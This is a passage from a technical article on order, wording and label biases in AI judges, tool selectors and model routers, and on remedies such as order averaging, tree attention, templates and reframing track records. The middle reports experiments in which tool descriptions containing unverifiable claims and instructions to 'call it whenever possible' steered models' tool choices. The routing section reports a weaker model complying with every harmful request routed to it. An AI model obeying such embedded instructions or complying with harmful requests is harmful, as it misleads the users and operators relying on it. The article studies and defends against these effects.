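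Averaging over all possible orders guarantees that the original order has no effect, but it takes two calls for two candidates and 120 for five. A smaller set of orders gives the same guarantee if the software always builds it from the same standard list of the candidates, such as an alphabetical one. Liu and colleagues tested a method of this kind. It scores each option alone, keeps the most probable ones, and averages over the rotations of this shortlist from a fixed starting order. The method removed the effect of order entirely, but the model had to process 14 to 32 times as much text.

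Wei and colleagues combined just two calls, one with the options in their usual order and one with the order reversed. They multiplied each option's two probabilities and chose the option with the highest product. With GPT-3.5, this raised average accuracy by 1.8 to 4.4 points on six sets of questions. But reversal only partly balances positions when there are more than two options. For example, the third option in a list of five stays third.

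### Swapping two candidates

A stricter rule for two candidates is to run both orders and accept the verdict only if the two runs agree. If a judge picks answer A with probability *p* when A comes first and *q* when A comes second, and the runs are independent, the rule accepts A with probability *pq*, accepts B with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and otherwise gives no verdict. With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.6, it accepts A in 54% of comparisons and B in 4%, and leaves 42% unresolved.

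The share of pairs that the rule leaves unresolved is the judge's flip rate, so developers can estimate it from published flip rates. At the rates that Norman and colleagues measured, the median judge would leave 9% of the MT-Bench pairs unresolved, and GPT-4o-mini would leave 38% of the JudgeBench pairs unresolved. The developer needs a plan for these cases, such as calling a tie, asking a stronger judge or a person, or choosing the cheaper model.

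Discarding unresolved pairs distorts the comparison. Averaged over both orders, the judge in the example prefers A 75% of the time, but A wins 93% of the accepted verdicts. Counting each unresolved pair as half a win for each side restores the 75% figure, because A wins 54% of all pairs outright and is credited with half of the 42% that are unresolved. Discarding also tends to remove the pairs whose answers are closest in quality, because order affects those verdicts most.

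Agreement doesn't show that a verdict is right, since a judge that always prefers the longer answer never contradicts itself.

For models that return only text, Wei and colleagues used about 200 examples to find the option letter that the model chose most often. Whenever the model picked that letter, they replaced its answer with the one it gave when the options were listed in reverse. In the tests that reversed the order of the options, PaLM 2 and Gemini Pro improved on five of six sets of questions, though by no more than about 1.5 points. On the remaining set, Winogrande, accuracy fell for all six models. Winogrande was the only set with two options per question, so this method seems poorly suited to choosing between two candidates.

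### Correcting the probabilities

If a model tends to choose options in certain positions, whatever the query, it should be possible to measure this bias once and correct every answer for it. After that, each query needs only one call, but the model must output probabilities.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to the candidate listed first and 0.40 to the one listed second, and that its averages over many balanced trials are 0.65 for the first position and 0.35 for the second. Dividing each probability by the average for its position gives 0.60/0.65 = 0.92 for the first candidate and 0.40/0.35 = 1.14 for the second, so the corrected choice is the second candidate.

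The trials must be balanced because otherwise the correction may remove useful information. If a retriever usually puts the best tool first, a good selector will often pick the first tool, and dividing by that frequency would penalise correct choices. PriDe, a method from *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), avoids this by asking a small share of the questions with their options in several orders. Each option then appears in different places, so the effect of its content cancels out of the estimate.

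PriDe mostly changes answers that the model gave with low confidence. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the highest probability among the options averaged 0.81 over all questions, but only 0.50 over those where PriDe changed the answer. This is desirable in a correction for order, because order should matter little when one candidate is clearly better.

The measured benefits are mixed. Wei and colleagues divided GPT-3.5's probabilities by how often it chose each letter. In tests that varied the order of the options, this correction raised accuracy by about a percentage point or less on four of the six question sets and by 4.7 points on Winogrande. The largest gain, 8.4 points, was on a set of five-option mathematics problems, but it only took the model from 14.2% to 22.6%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

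Liu and colleagues found no benefit from correcting for position. When they adapted PriDe, which was designed for option letters, to correct for position, the gap between average and worst-case accuracy grew from 10.4 to 12.5 points. This was probably due in part to a noisy estimate, since one of their test sets has 151 options and PriDe used only 5% of its 200 questions, or 10. But a second correction, fitted on labelled data, also left the gap at 10.4 points, probably because the effect of order differed from question to question. A single correction for each position can remove a general preference for the first position, but not one that reverses from one question to the next.

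Before using such a correction, a developer can check whether the model favours the same position on nearly all close choices. If it does, the correction may work. If the model's choice often changes when the options are reordered, but it favours no position overall, there is no consistent bias for the correction to remove.

### Changing the model

Liu and colleagues trained a model on shuffled lists to teach it to ignore order, using a new random order for every question in each pass through the training data. This reduced the gap only slightly, from 10.4 points to 9.8 after two passes and 9.5 after four. Average accuracy on kinds of data that were not in the training set fell from 59.5% to 57.1% after four passes, which suggests overfitting. *PEARL* (2025) uses a second network to find orders that the model handles badly, then trains the model on those. It reports better average performance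 and robustness, but mainly for the order of worked examples in a prompt.

*The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) suggests one reason why training alone may not be enough to remove order effects. A model could ignore order by first restoring any shuffled list to a standard order, but the paper proves that a network with only attention layers and a causal mask cannot learn to do this. Removing the mask raised accuracy on the task from chance to nearly perfect. These results point to the mask as an obstacle, though the proof doesn't cover complete language models or rule out other ways of ignoring order.

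Another approach is to find the part of a model's internal state that represents position and remove it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests this on reward models, which score answers and often guide the training of other models. All the tested models had position bias, which the intervention reduced in many cases but did not eliminate.

Wang and colleagues instead change the attention calculation so that the order of the candidates cannot affect the result. Their method, PINE, needs no training. It applies the following steps in every layer:

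1. It lets the candidates draw on each other in both directions. Within each candidate, the causal mask stays in place, so the words keep their order.
2. For each candidate, it calculates how relevant every other candidate is, without using position encodings. It averages over tokens so that long candidates don't gain an advantage.
3. It assigns new positions according to these scores, with the most relevant candidates nearest. Tokens after the list, including the model's answer, rank the candidates in the same way.

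None of these steps uses the original order, so the output is the same for every order. But PINE took about twice as long as the ordinary model to judge two answers and about eight times as long to answer questions from 20 documents, with code that Wang and colleagues had not optimised.

PINE reportedly raised the accuracy of Llama 3 70B on RewardBench's reasoning questions from 78.9% with shuffled answers to 87.6%. This comparison probably overstates the gain. The ordinary model scored 87.8% when the better answer was always first and 80.3% when it was always second, so it should score about 84% with shuffled answers. The reported 78.9% is lower than both scores, for no obvious reason. Measured against 84%, PINE's gain is about 3.5 points instead of 8.7. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the same calculation reduces the gain from 8.1 points to less than half a point. PINE still guarantees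 that order has no effect, but the evidence that it also makes judges much more accurate is weaker than the reported gains suggest.

In a simpler design, tree attention, each candidate attends only to the question and its own text, and all candidates start at the same position number. The model then makes its choice using a final token that attends to everything. Liu and colleagues compared this with the other remedies on one model, which they built from Qwen3 1.7B. The table gives averages over seven sets of questions. The loss is the gap between average and worst-case accuracy.

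| Method | Average accuracy | Loss in points | Text processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 67.9% | 10.4 | 1× |
| PriDe, applied to places | 67.9% | 12.5 | 1× |
| Training on shuffled lists, two passes | 68.6% | 9.8 | 1× |
| Average over 2 random orders | 68.3% | 7.0 | 2× |
| Average over 4 random orders | 68.5% | 5.0 | 4× |
| Average over 8 random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 | 8× |
| Shortlist, then all its rotations | 68.5% | 0 | 14–32× |
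| Separate encoding | 60.5% | 0 | 1× |
| Tree attention, no retraining | 66.8% | 0 | 1× |
| Tree attention, used in training | 67.9% | 0 | 1× |

Training with tree attention did not reduce the model's overall accuracy, and each training step took about 20% longer. The model's median response time on the exam questions was 39 milliseconds, compared with 36 for the uncorrected model. Separate encoding, in which the model processes each option without seeing the question, did much worse. On questions such as "which of these is *not* …", its accuracy was 44.4%, compared with 68.0% for the uncorrected model.

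Keeping candidates apart seems to work less well when the model has to write an answer or compare long texts. Wang and colleagues tested a similar older design on Llama 3 8B, also without retraining. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 61.7%, compared with 64.8% for the ordinary model with shuffled answers. A judge may need to compare two answers in detail, while a selector can often assess short tool descriptions separately.

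Another weakness of methods that rearrange positions without retraining is that they give the model position patterns it never saw in training, as *RoToR* (2025) notes. *RoToR* reduces this mismatch by changing the position numbers as little as possible. It also adds a step that decides which inputs to treat as unordered, since order matters in some lists. For example, an option such as "both of the above" changes its meaning when it moves. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) avoids the mismatch by training the model with a new mask and new position encodings, and reports equal or better performance at the original speed.

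A model unaffected by order can be less accurate on average than one that is affected. Liu and colleagues' larger model with tree attention answered 74.3% of questions correctly, whatever the order. Another model, d3-mini, averaged 78.9%, although it answered only 72.7% of questions correctly in every tested order. The two models differ in training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about tree attention itself. But a developer who needs the most correct answers over many calls would choose d3-mini, despite its order effect.

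All of these methods require access to the model's internals, so a developer who only calls a hosted model can't use them unless the provider builds them in. Two small open decision models, Von and bev-decider, already use tree attention.

### Filtering, then drawing at random

Blankenstein and colleagues replace the language model's final choice with a random draw. A smaller model, Qwen3 14B, reads the query and the list of tools and returns only the tools that can do the task. The software then draws one of these with equal probability and gives only that tool to the main model. This adds one call to the smaller model.

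The filter was tested on 1,000 queries with eight tools each, of which two to five could do the task. Almost all the tools it kept were suitable (precision 0.996), but it dropped about one suitable tool in nine (recall 0.886).

When GPT-4.1 mini used this method on the clusters of five interchangeable tools, position bias fell from 0.422 to 0.079 and candidate bias from 0.338 to 0.108. The remaining bias is larger than chance alone would usually produce in 500 independent trials. One reason may be that GPT-4.1 mini had trouble using one of the weather services, as noted earlier. The filter may also add bias, because it too is a language model reading an ordered list.

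The filter's mistakes matter most when there are few suitable tools. With only two, its recall was 0.772. It returned exactly the right pair for 163 of 300 queries. For the other 137, it kept one suitable tool and dropped the other, which left the random draw with only one option. If it dropped the same tool every time, that tool would get 27% of the calls and its competitor 73%. Recall doesn't reveal whether this happens, so a tester would need to reorder the filter's list and record which tools it drops.

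The random draw removes every bias between tools A and B, but it also discards any knowledge of which is better, and this is the method's main limit. Both tools can do the job, so a perfect filter keeps both. A succeeds on 90% of calls and B on 80%, so drawing between them with equal probability succeeds on 85%. That is 50 more failures per 1,000 calls than always choosing A, and no better than always taking the first of the two from a shuffled list.

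Giving each tool an equal share of calls is the right aim when the tools are equally good, or when nobody yet knows which is better. It is fair to providers and spreads the calls so that no single service gets overloaded. It also helps at the start, because every tool builds a track record and one unlucky failure cannot exclude a good tool forever.

Once the records show that one tool is more reliable, continuing to split calls equally causes avoidable failures. About 200 calls to each tool give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 90% and 80%, by the same calculation used to size an order test. Collecting those calls by random draw causes about 20 more failures than always choosing A, the better tool. After that, the developer can keep the filter but choose the tool with the best record, drawing at random only among tools whose records are too similar to tell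 apart.

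## Testing whether descriptions and labels decide the choice

Shuffling the list stops one tool from always having the best place, but a selector can still favour a tool because of its name or description. Averaging over orders and changing the attention calculation have the same limit. To find out whether part of a listing causes this preference, a tester has to change that part and see whether the choices change.

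### Changing one part at a time

The test starts with two listings for the same function, so that neither tool is the better choice. The tester changes one part of one listing, runs the same queries with the tools in both orders, and compares how often the selector picks each version. The rest of the prompt must stay fixed, because a tester who edits the general instructions and a description together can't tell which edit changed the selector's choices. Blankenstein and colleagues found that rewording the general instructions to GPT-3.5 shifted its choices among tools, in some cases radically.

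It helps to test two identical listings first. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test, in which GPT-4.1 called the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, called the first correctly in 76.7% of cases and the second in none. With a selector that favors the first tool this strongly, an even split between two versions of a listing may only mean that position outweighed the edit.

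Li and colleagues applied the procedure to tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Under MCP, the model receives the name of the server that offers the tool, the tool's name, a description and a list of parameters. The researchers based their variants on a collection of 367,174 real tools, where listings for the same job differ greatly; the 169 tools named "send_email", for example, use 78 different sets of parameters. The candidates in each comparison differed only in one of the four parts of the listing and in a random two-letter code that identified them. Each code appeared with each version equally often, so a preference for a particular code could not be mistaken for an effect of the edit.

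### Claims that any provider can make

Providers paid per call have a motive to exploit the wording of tool descriptions. To measure how much they could gain, Faghih and colleagues took 258 queries, each with one suitable tool, from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool calling. They added a copy of each tool with an edited description and ran each query with the two tools in both orders, which gave 516 cases. A tool counted as correctly used in a case if the model called it at least once with the right inputs and never with wrong ones. The table shows the edited copy's rate of correct use divided by the original's.

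| Change to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be the most effective function for the purpose | 4.41 | 3.19 |
| Tells the model to call it whenever possible | 3.02 | 1.96 |
| Both of these | 7.48 | 7.84 |
| Claims active maintenance | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| Adds a usage example | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| "Trusted by OpenAI" | 1.31 | 1.06 |
| "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide" | 1.29 | 1.01 |
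| Longer text | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| Professional tone | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Adds a translation | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| Several of these edits combined | 12.19 | 11.22 |

With the combined edit, GPT-4.1 used the copy correctly in 75.6% of cases and the original in 6.2%. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 69.6% and 6.2%, although this model had never correctly called the second of two identical tools. The share of cases in which GPT-4.1 used at least one of the tools correctly stayed at about 80%, so the edits moved calls from one tool to the other without making the model better at the task.

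A request to call a tool whenever possible contains no information about the tool, so a selector should ignore it. A claim that the tool is the most effective deserves little more weight, since any provider can make it.

Faghih and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-7B as much more resistant to famous names than GPT-4.1. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because with names or user counts in the description, each version scored between 37% and 39%, the same as if the model had always chosen the first tool. The names may have had an effect too weak to show.

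A larger test covered ten models and 1,316 cases. On average, the copy with both the claim and the request scored 81.8%, against 7.3% for the original. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, called this copy correctly in 87.2% of cases and never called the original correctly, so reasoning gave no protection. Adding more selling points did not reliably help: with o4-mini, the combined edit contained the same sentence but beat the original by only 45.4% to 37.8%.

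The ratios can mislead because they depend heavily on how rarely the model calls the losing tool. In the larger test, the claim and request together gave a ratio of about 19 for Qwen2.5-7B and 8 for GPT-4.1, even though the edited copy scored slightly higher with GPT-4.1 (87.5%) than with Qwen2.5-7B (83.5%). Most of the ten models are small, and all date from 2025 or earlier, so a developer should measure the effect again on the model they use.

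### Scrambled and swapped text

Blankenstein and colleagues instead destroyed information in the listings for their groups of five interchangeable tools, by replacing names, descriptions or parameter explanations with random text or swapping them between tools. They then calculated the total variation distance between the tools' shares of the calls before and after each change.

Scrambling all the descriptions and parameter explanations shifted 45% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices on average. Scrambling only the most popular tool's description shifted 42%, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools shifted 34%. Changing only the names had smaller and less predictable effects, and scrambling only the parameter explanations had the smallest effect. GPT-3.5's choices shifted less overall, but they also depended more on descriptions than on names or parameters.

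These averages combine groups of tools that responded very differently. In one group, swapping two tools' descriptions reversed which tool was more popular. In another, the swap changed very little, and in a third it also affected the shares of tools whose text had stayed the same. An operator therefore can't assume that improving one tool's description will take calls only from its closest rival.

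Destroying the text also did not make the choices more even. When Gemini had little meaningful text to go on, its choices were about 0.42 away from an even split, compared with 0.365 in the main test. A selector without useful information seems to fall back on something else, such as an odd preference for certain strings, instead of choosing at random.

Blankenstein and colleagues also tested whether seven features of their 50 tools predict how often models choose them. The features included a tool's age, the length of its description and the description's similarity to the queries. Similarity was the best predictor, but the evidence is weak. Of the 21 correlations they report for three models, only two are statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. Both are correlations between similarity and a model's choices, for Gemini (0.33) and Qwen3 (0.41).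 The same correlation for GPT-4.1 mini was only 0.11.

All seven features together explained between 14.3% and 38.7% of the variation in popularity, depending on the model. These figures are inflated, because seven random features would explain 7/49, or about 14%, of the variation among 50 tools on average. The result for GPT-4.1 mini (14.3%) is therefore no better than chance. The standard correction for the number of features lowers the range to between zero and 28%. The scrambling experiments are much better evidence that descriptions matter, because the researchers changed the text themselves.

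### When parameters matter

Li and colleagues found that parameters had the largest and most consistent effect, which seems to contradict these results. The findings differ partly because Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the text that explains the parameters, while Li and colleagues changed the parameters' names and structure.

In most of these comparisons, the models preferred the more common form. Among the statistically significant estimates from the researchers' logit model, the median size was 3.82 for parameters and 1.48 for server names. Between two otherwise equal tools, a model would pick the favoured version about 98% and 81% of the time, respectively. Descriptions that explained the parameters or the returned values also attracted more calls in 21 of 30 comparisons, and the effect was not statistically significant in the other nine. However, the researchers kept the rest of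 the listing in its less common or less complete form. A model may rely more on the parameters when the description is brief, so their effect may be smaller in a well-documented listing.

Some of these preferences are reasonable. The five models chose between two email tools, one of which had a field named "to". They picked the other tool only 1% to 10% of the time when its field was named "recipient_id", but 35% to 51% of the time when it was named "receiver". A field name did not have to repeat a word from the request for a model to pick that tool. The models probably avoided "recipient_id" because it suggests an internal account number, and the request contained only an email address. Both tools did the same job, but the selector had no information showing this.

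A similar pattern appeared with tools for proposing a change to a code repository. All five models preferred the tool with separate fields for the repository's owner and name when the request gave them separately. When the request gave them as a single path, the preference weakened in every model and reversed in Qwen3.7-Plus. The models appear to favour the tool whose inputs they can fill in with the least conversion, which is sensible if conversion sometimes goes wrong. Before calling a difference in choice a framing effect, a tester should therefore check that the two listings look equivalent to someone who can read only the listings.

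### Preferences from training

A model can also favour a provider because its training data included text about that provider. To test this, Blankenstein and colleagues further trained Qwen3 8B on about 3.5 million tokens of text about a single language-identification service. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate the text, which repeatedly mentioned the service's name and description in varied styles, including blog notes and troubleshooting checklists.

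Before this training, Qwen3 picked the service in 0.6% of 500 runs. The share rose to 12.2% after a third of the text but only to 12.8% after all of it, still below an even share of 20%. The only comparison was with earlier versions of the same model, so some of the change could have come from extra training of any kind. But the jump is large enough to make it plausible that widely discussed tools have an advantage that competitors can't fully remove by editing their descriptions.

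### Why asking the selector is a poor test

A tester could look for bias more quickly by asking the selector which kinds of candidate it trusts. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) compares such answers with actual choices. The researchers asked eight models from 2024 or earlier to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending music. Every model rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

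For six of these tasks, the researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes. Each model had to bet $100 on either the human or the algorithm. One was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the human had the better record in half of the trials. A model that followed the records would have bet on the algorithm half the time, but the models bet on it 53% to 70% of the time, depending on the task.

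According to the study's regression estimates, smaller models found the better predictor about 78% of the time when it was the algorithm, but only 31% of the time when it was the human. Larger models found it 97% and 68% of the time, respectively. When both predictors were algorithms, with labels such as "Algorithm A" and "Algorithm B", the models as a group showed no consistent preference, which suggests that the human and algorithm labels caused the difference.

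Giving the label some weight is defensible, since ten results are not many. But if the models had bet according to their stated trust, the label should have moved their bets towards the human.

This pattern changed when Bo and colleagues repeated the study in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Average ratings of the algorithm and the human were close to equal, though all six models rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would explain. The models also bet much more accurately. By the same kind of estimate, the smaller models bet correctly about 98% of the time when the algorithm was better and 93% when the human was, a difference just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). Ratings now favoured the algorithm more than bets did, the reverse of the earlier mismatch.

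A developer who had asked the 2024 models about their preferences would have corrected for a bias against algorithms and made the real bias worse. Assuming that stated preferences are always the opposite of real ones wouldn't fix this, because the direction of the mismatch changed in less than two years. Part of the gap may exist because the models had no performance data when they gave their ratings, but that doesn't make the ratings more useful, since a working selector often has such data. Reading the model's reasoning may not help much either, because Blankenstein and colleagues noticed that models often gave no explicit reason for picking a tool.

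The safer test is to keep the track records the same, swap the labels, and count the choices.

### Routers and the wording of the query

A trained router often receives only the query, without descriptions of the candidates. The equivalent test for such a router is to reword the query without changing its difficulty.

In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026) tested three open routers trained on people's preferences between answers and two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock. The open routers chose between a strong model, GPT-4o, and a weaker one, such as Llama 3 8B. Many of the test questions were deliberately easy, such as "Calculate 15 − 62", so the weaker model should have been able to answer them just as well.

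One of the open routers sent GPT-4o all the simple arithmetic and coding questions and 99.8% of a set of easy programming exercises, but only 20% of writing tasks. The researchers also added words related to mathematics or coding to queries about other subjects that the router had been sending to the weaker model. This changed 98% of the decisions on average.

The commercial routers did better than the open routers on simple code questions, sending about 30% of these to their stronger model, but they still sent it 64% and 70% of the simple arithmetic questions. They chose between different pairs of models, so the comparison is only rough.

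If mathematics questions are harder on average and the router can't judge individual questions, sending them all to the stronger model may be the best it can do. But a router that reacts to mathematical words in a writing task is relying on a poor indicator of difficulty. Raising the threshold for using the stronger model doesn't solve this. On one set of test questions, raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the share of mathematics questions going to GPT-4o from 100% to zero, but also sent more questions on other subjects to the weaker model.

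The same pattern can affect safety. The open router sent only 4% of a set of harmful requests to GPT-4o and most of the rest to Mistral 7B. GPT-4o refused all the plainly worded requests, while Mistral 7B complied with every one. Kassem and colleagues found that most of these requests closely resembled examples in the router's training data that had the same routing outcome. A router that learns which model people preferred for similar questions may therefore learn to send harmful requests to the model least likely to refuse them.

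### A common template

The most direct remedy for persuasive descriptions is to present every tool in the same format. A template might have fields for what the tool does, when to use it, its inputs and outputs, its limits and its price. It would exclude slogans and requests to call the tool.

An operator can remove those requests without losing information, since they contain no facts. Other claims are harder to judge. Active maintenance, for example, may well make a tool more reliable. An operator can replace that claim with the date of the last update, which is easy to check and compare.

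*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of 10,831 MCP servers, gives some idea of which fields matter. The researchers introduced faults into descriptions and measured the effect on language models' choices. Explaining clearly what a tool does and when to use it had the largest effect (11.6%), followed by accuracy (8.8%). Among equivalent servers, one whose description met the researchers' quality standard was picked 72% of the time, compared with an even share of 20%.

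A provider can benefit from that result by improving a description, but an operator who applies the template to only some tools will create the difference the template was meant to remove. The operator should convert all the listings at once and keep a new tool out of the list until its description is in the same format.

Standardising the parameters takes more work. The operator can show the selector the same set of inputs for every email tool, such as a "to" field for the recipient, and have software translate them into each provider's format. This removes preferences based on field names. But if only one tool can copy in a second recipient and the common set leaves out that field, the selector can no longer identify that tool. Optional fields that only some tools support therefore need to stay visible.

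A template can also remove information the selector needs. Without a field for coverage, for example, the selector may send a question about Peru to the weather service that covers only Europe. If every listing is almost identical, the choice is likely to depend on position, as happened when Li and colleagues varied only the names of tools. A common template therefore works best when combined with one of the remedies for order bias.

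### Neutral names

Replacing "Algorithm" and "Cardiologist" with two neutral labels would remove the cue that influenced the bets in the study by Bo and colleagues. An operator can do the same by giving each tool or model a random code and translating the selected code back into the real name. Drawing new codes for each query keeps any one candidate from holding a code that the selector happens to favor, but changing the prompt makes it harder to reuse stored computation.

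Hiding a candidate's name discards whatever the selector has correctly learned about it. If a well-known translation service is more reliable, its name is useful evidence when the operator has no results for it yet. The name becomes less useful as results accumulate, and what the selector associates with it may be out of date, since a model's training data can't describe a version released later. Neutral names are easiest to justify when the operator has enough results to judge the candidates without relying on reputation.

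They may not be enough on their own. In the extra-training experiment, the model read the service's description as well as its name, and could perhaps still recognise the service from that description. An operator who wants to hide the provider's identity should therefore rewrite the description too. The results for tone suggest that the style of the rewrite matters little, at least for GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, as long as the facts stay the same.

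### Descriptions checked against behaviour

A description that a provider writes to a template can still be wrong. Wang and colleagues found incorrect explanations of parameters in 3,449 of the servers they studied, about a third, and missing descriptions of return values in 3,093. Operators can reduce such errors by writing the descriptions themselves and calling each tool with test inputs before listing it. For the weather service, they would request forecasts for several parts of the world and record which requests succeed.

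Faghih and colleagues argue that training models to be less sensitive to wording can only partly solve the problem, because nothing ensures that a tool's description matches what the tool does. They recommend giving selectors information about how tools have behaved in use, collected from other programs by a trusted third party or through a decentralised system. They did not test this, but it addresses the underlying problem better than such training does.

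Checking descriptions takes repeated work because an update can make an accurate one wrong, and tests can still miss rare failures. This work is realistic for a company with twenty tools but much harder for a marketplace with ten thousand. Central control of descriptions also creates a conflict of interest if the operator sells its own tools. Publishing the test results would let other providers challenge an unfair description.

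### Agreement across two wordings

When checking isn't practical, the software can run the selector with two different wordings and accept the choice only if both runs agree. This is the same rule used when swapping the order of two candidates, and it has the same drawbacks.

Accepting a choice only when runs with two different wordings agree works badly if one of the wordings contains a strong sales claim. Suppose tool A is better than tool B, and a selector picks A 70% of the time with neutral descriptions but only 10% of the time when B's description includes a slogan. If the two runs are independent, they agree on A in 7% of cases and on B in 27%, and the other 66% remain unresolved. B therefore wins 79% of the accepted choices, compared with 30% if the operator had used only the neutral wording.

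The operator should therefore supply both wordings, and neither should contain claims that the operator hasn't checked. The rule is then useful for finding unstable choices, such as those where a synonym for one parameter changes the result. It can't detect a preference that both wordings trigger, for instance because both include the provider's name.

The same check can be used with routers. The software rewrites the query, routes both versions, and uses the stronger model if the two decisions differ. But rewriting can remove details that make a question difficult, and for a cheap query the extra model call may cost more than the router saves. Most services would do better to run this check on a sample of past queries, and to retrain or replace the router if many decisions change.

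## Presenting past results so that wording does not decide

A common template can include a field for each tool's track record, which is better evidence than any claim in a description. But how the operator writes that record can change which tool the selector picks.

### Two impressions of the same record

If tool A succeeds 90% of the time and tool B 80%, A's success rate is 1.125 times B's, but B's failure rate is twice A's. A selector that compares ratios therefore has a stronger reason to prefer A when the results are given as failure rates than when they are given as success rates.

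If the tools cost the same, A is the better choice either way. But suppose A costs 1.2 cents per call and B costs 1 cent. A selector shown success rates may pick B because A costs 20% more for only 12.5% more successes. A selector shown failure rates may pick A because 20% more money halves the failures. Both calculations are correct, but the better choice depends on how much a failed call costs. If a failure costs *L* cents, a call costs 1.2 + 0.1*L* cents on average with A and 1 + 0.2*L* cents with B, so A is better whenever *L* is more than 2.

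Comparing tools by success rate gives a different impression from comparing them by failure rate, and the difference grows as the tools become more reliable. If A succeeds on 99.9% of calls and B on 99.8%, their success rates look almost identical, but B fails twice as often.

A list can also mix the two wordings, especially if providers write up their own results. A selector might then read that option A "fails on 10% of calls" and option B "succeeds on 80% of calls". Option A has the better record, but its entry mentions only failure.

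### Converting the records

Outcome reframing means rewriting track records in another or a common form before the selector sees them, so that wording does not decide the choice. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Count each tool's successes and failures from the logs, with the same definition of failure for every tool.
2. Convert the counts to the same denominator, such as 100 calls, and state separately how many calls the record covers.
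3. Show successes and failures together.
4. Give the cost of a failure as a separate number.
5. On a sample of queries, run the choice once with only success rates and once with only failure rates, and flag the queries where the selector's choice differs.

For the two tools, the selector might see this:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, per 100 calls | 90 | 80 |
| Failed, per 100 calls | 10 | 20 |
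| Calls on record | 20 | 200 |
| Price per call | 1.2 cents | 1 cent |
| Cost of a failed call | 5 cents | 5 cents |

The definition of failure matters because some calls return only partial answers. If the log doesn't record these as failures, subtracting the failure rate from 100% overstates the success rate. Two providers may also count timeouts differently, and then rewording their figures won't make them comparable.

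The number of calls should appear on its own line, because giving every success rate per 100 calls hides it. Option A's "90 per 100" comes from 18 successes in 20 calls, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 70% to 97%. Option B's 160 successes in 200 calls are compatible with a range of about 74% to 85%. A's record is much weaker evidence, but the rates alone don't show this.

A failure can cost more with one tool than with another. Suppose that B's failures are error messages, which cost 5 cents each because the program has to try again, while A's are wrong answers that look right, which cost 20 cents each on average. A call to A then costs 1.2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.2 cents and a call to B costs 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 cents, so B is the better choice although it fails twice as often. If an operator writes "serious failures" instead of giving their cost, the selector has to estimate that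 cost, and the wording influences its choice again.

In the last step, as in a test of list order, the tester should count only the disagreements beyond the number that occur between runs with the same wording. When the wording does change the selector's choice, the software can calculate the average cost of a call to each tool and pick the cheaper one, as in the examples above. Asking the selector again is a poor way to settle the disagreement, since wording affects its answers.

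### One wording for every tool, or both

Showing both success and failure rates lets the selector make either comparison, and stating the cost of a failure helps it judge how much each one matters. An operator could save space by converting every failure rate into a success rate, so that "fails on 20% of calls" becomes "succeeds on 80% of calls". This would avoid penalizing a tool because its provider happened to mention failures, but it would put every tool in a gain frame. The selector would then see the success ratio of 1.125 but not the failure ratio of 2, so in the example with different prices it may keep picking B even when failures are expensive.

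With either method, software turns both versions into the same text, so the provider's original wording has no effect. The selector then passes the invariance test automatically, so the operator also needs to compare its choices with the calculated costs to check whether they are good.

Tests of the advice models give provide the best evidence that a standard form makes answers more consistent. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 scenarios about decisions such as whether to adopt a treatment or make an investment. Each scenario put the chance of a good outcome at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. The gain version stated this figure, and the loss version stated the chance that the good outcome would not occur. The models had to recommend the action, advise against it or answer "uncertain".

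The recommendation differed between the two versions in 32.4% of cases, ranging from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. In at least 92% of these changes, the loss version led to less favourable advice, such as "uncertain" instead of "yes". The recommendation switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6% of cases. This low rate may not carry over to tool selection, because a selector usually has to name a tool and can't answer "uncertain".

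However, wording seems to matter less when success is likely. The models also rated the risk of each action from 1 to 5. The loss version raised this rating by an average of 0.54 points when the chance of a good outcome was 20%, but by 0.11 points when it was 80%. Useful tools usually succeed, so the effect on tool choice could be smaller than the headline figure.

Zhang and colleagues then standardised how the prompt represented the probability, a step they call probability canonicalization. This cut the share of paired runs with different recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%. It is the closest published result to a test of outcome reframing, and the size of the drop is encouraging, but the study did not measure whether the more consistent advice was correct.

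The evidence for showing both wordings is weaker. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) had models choose between keeping a third of 600 units for certain and taking a gamble that kept all or nothing. Before choosing, a model could open up to four of seven cards with more information about the options. One card described outcomes as saved and another as lost, so a model that opened both saw both wordings.

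Without cards, all six models picked the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the scenario was worded in terms of losses. With two cards, the gap was smaller in every model. In GPT-4.1, it fell from 62 points to 11 with two cards and to 4 with four. In GPT-4o-mini, it fell from 60 points to 36 with two cards but rose to 66 with four.

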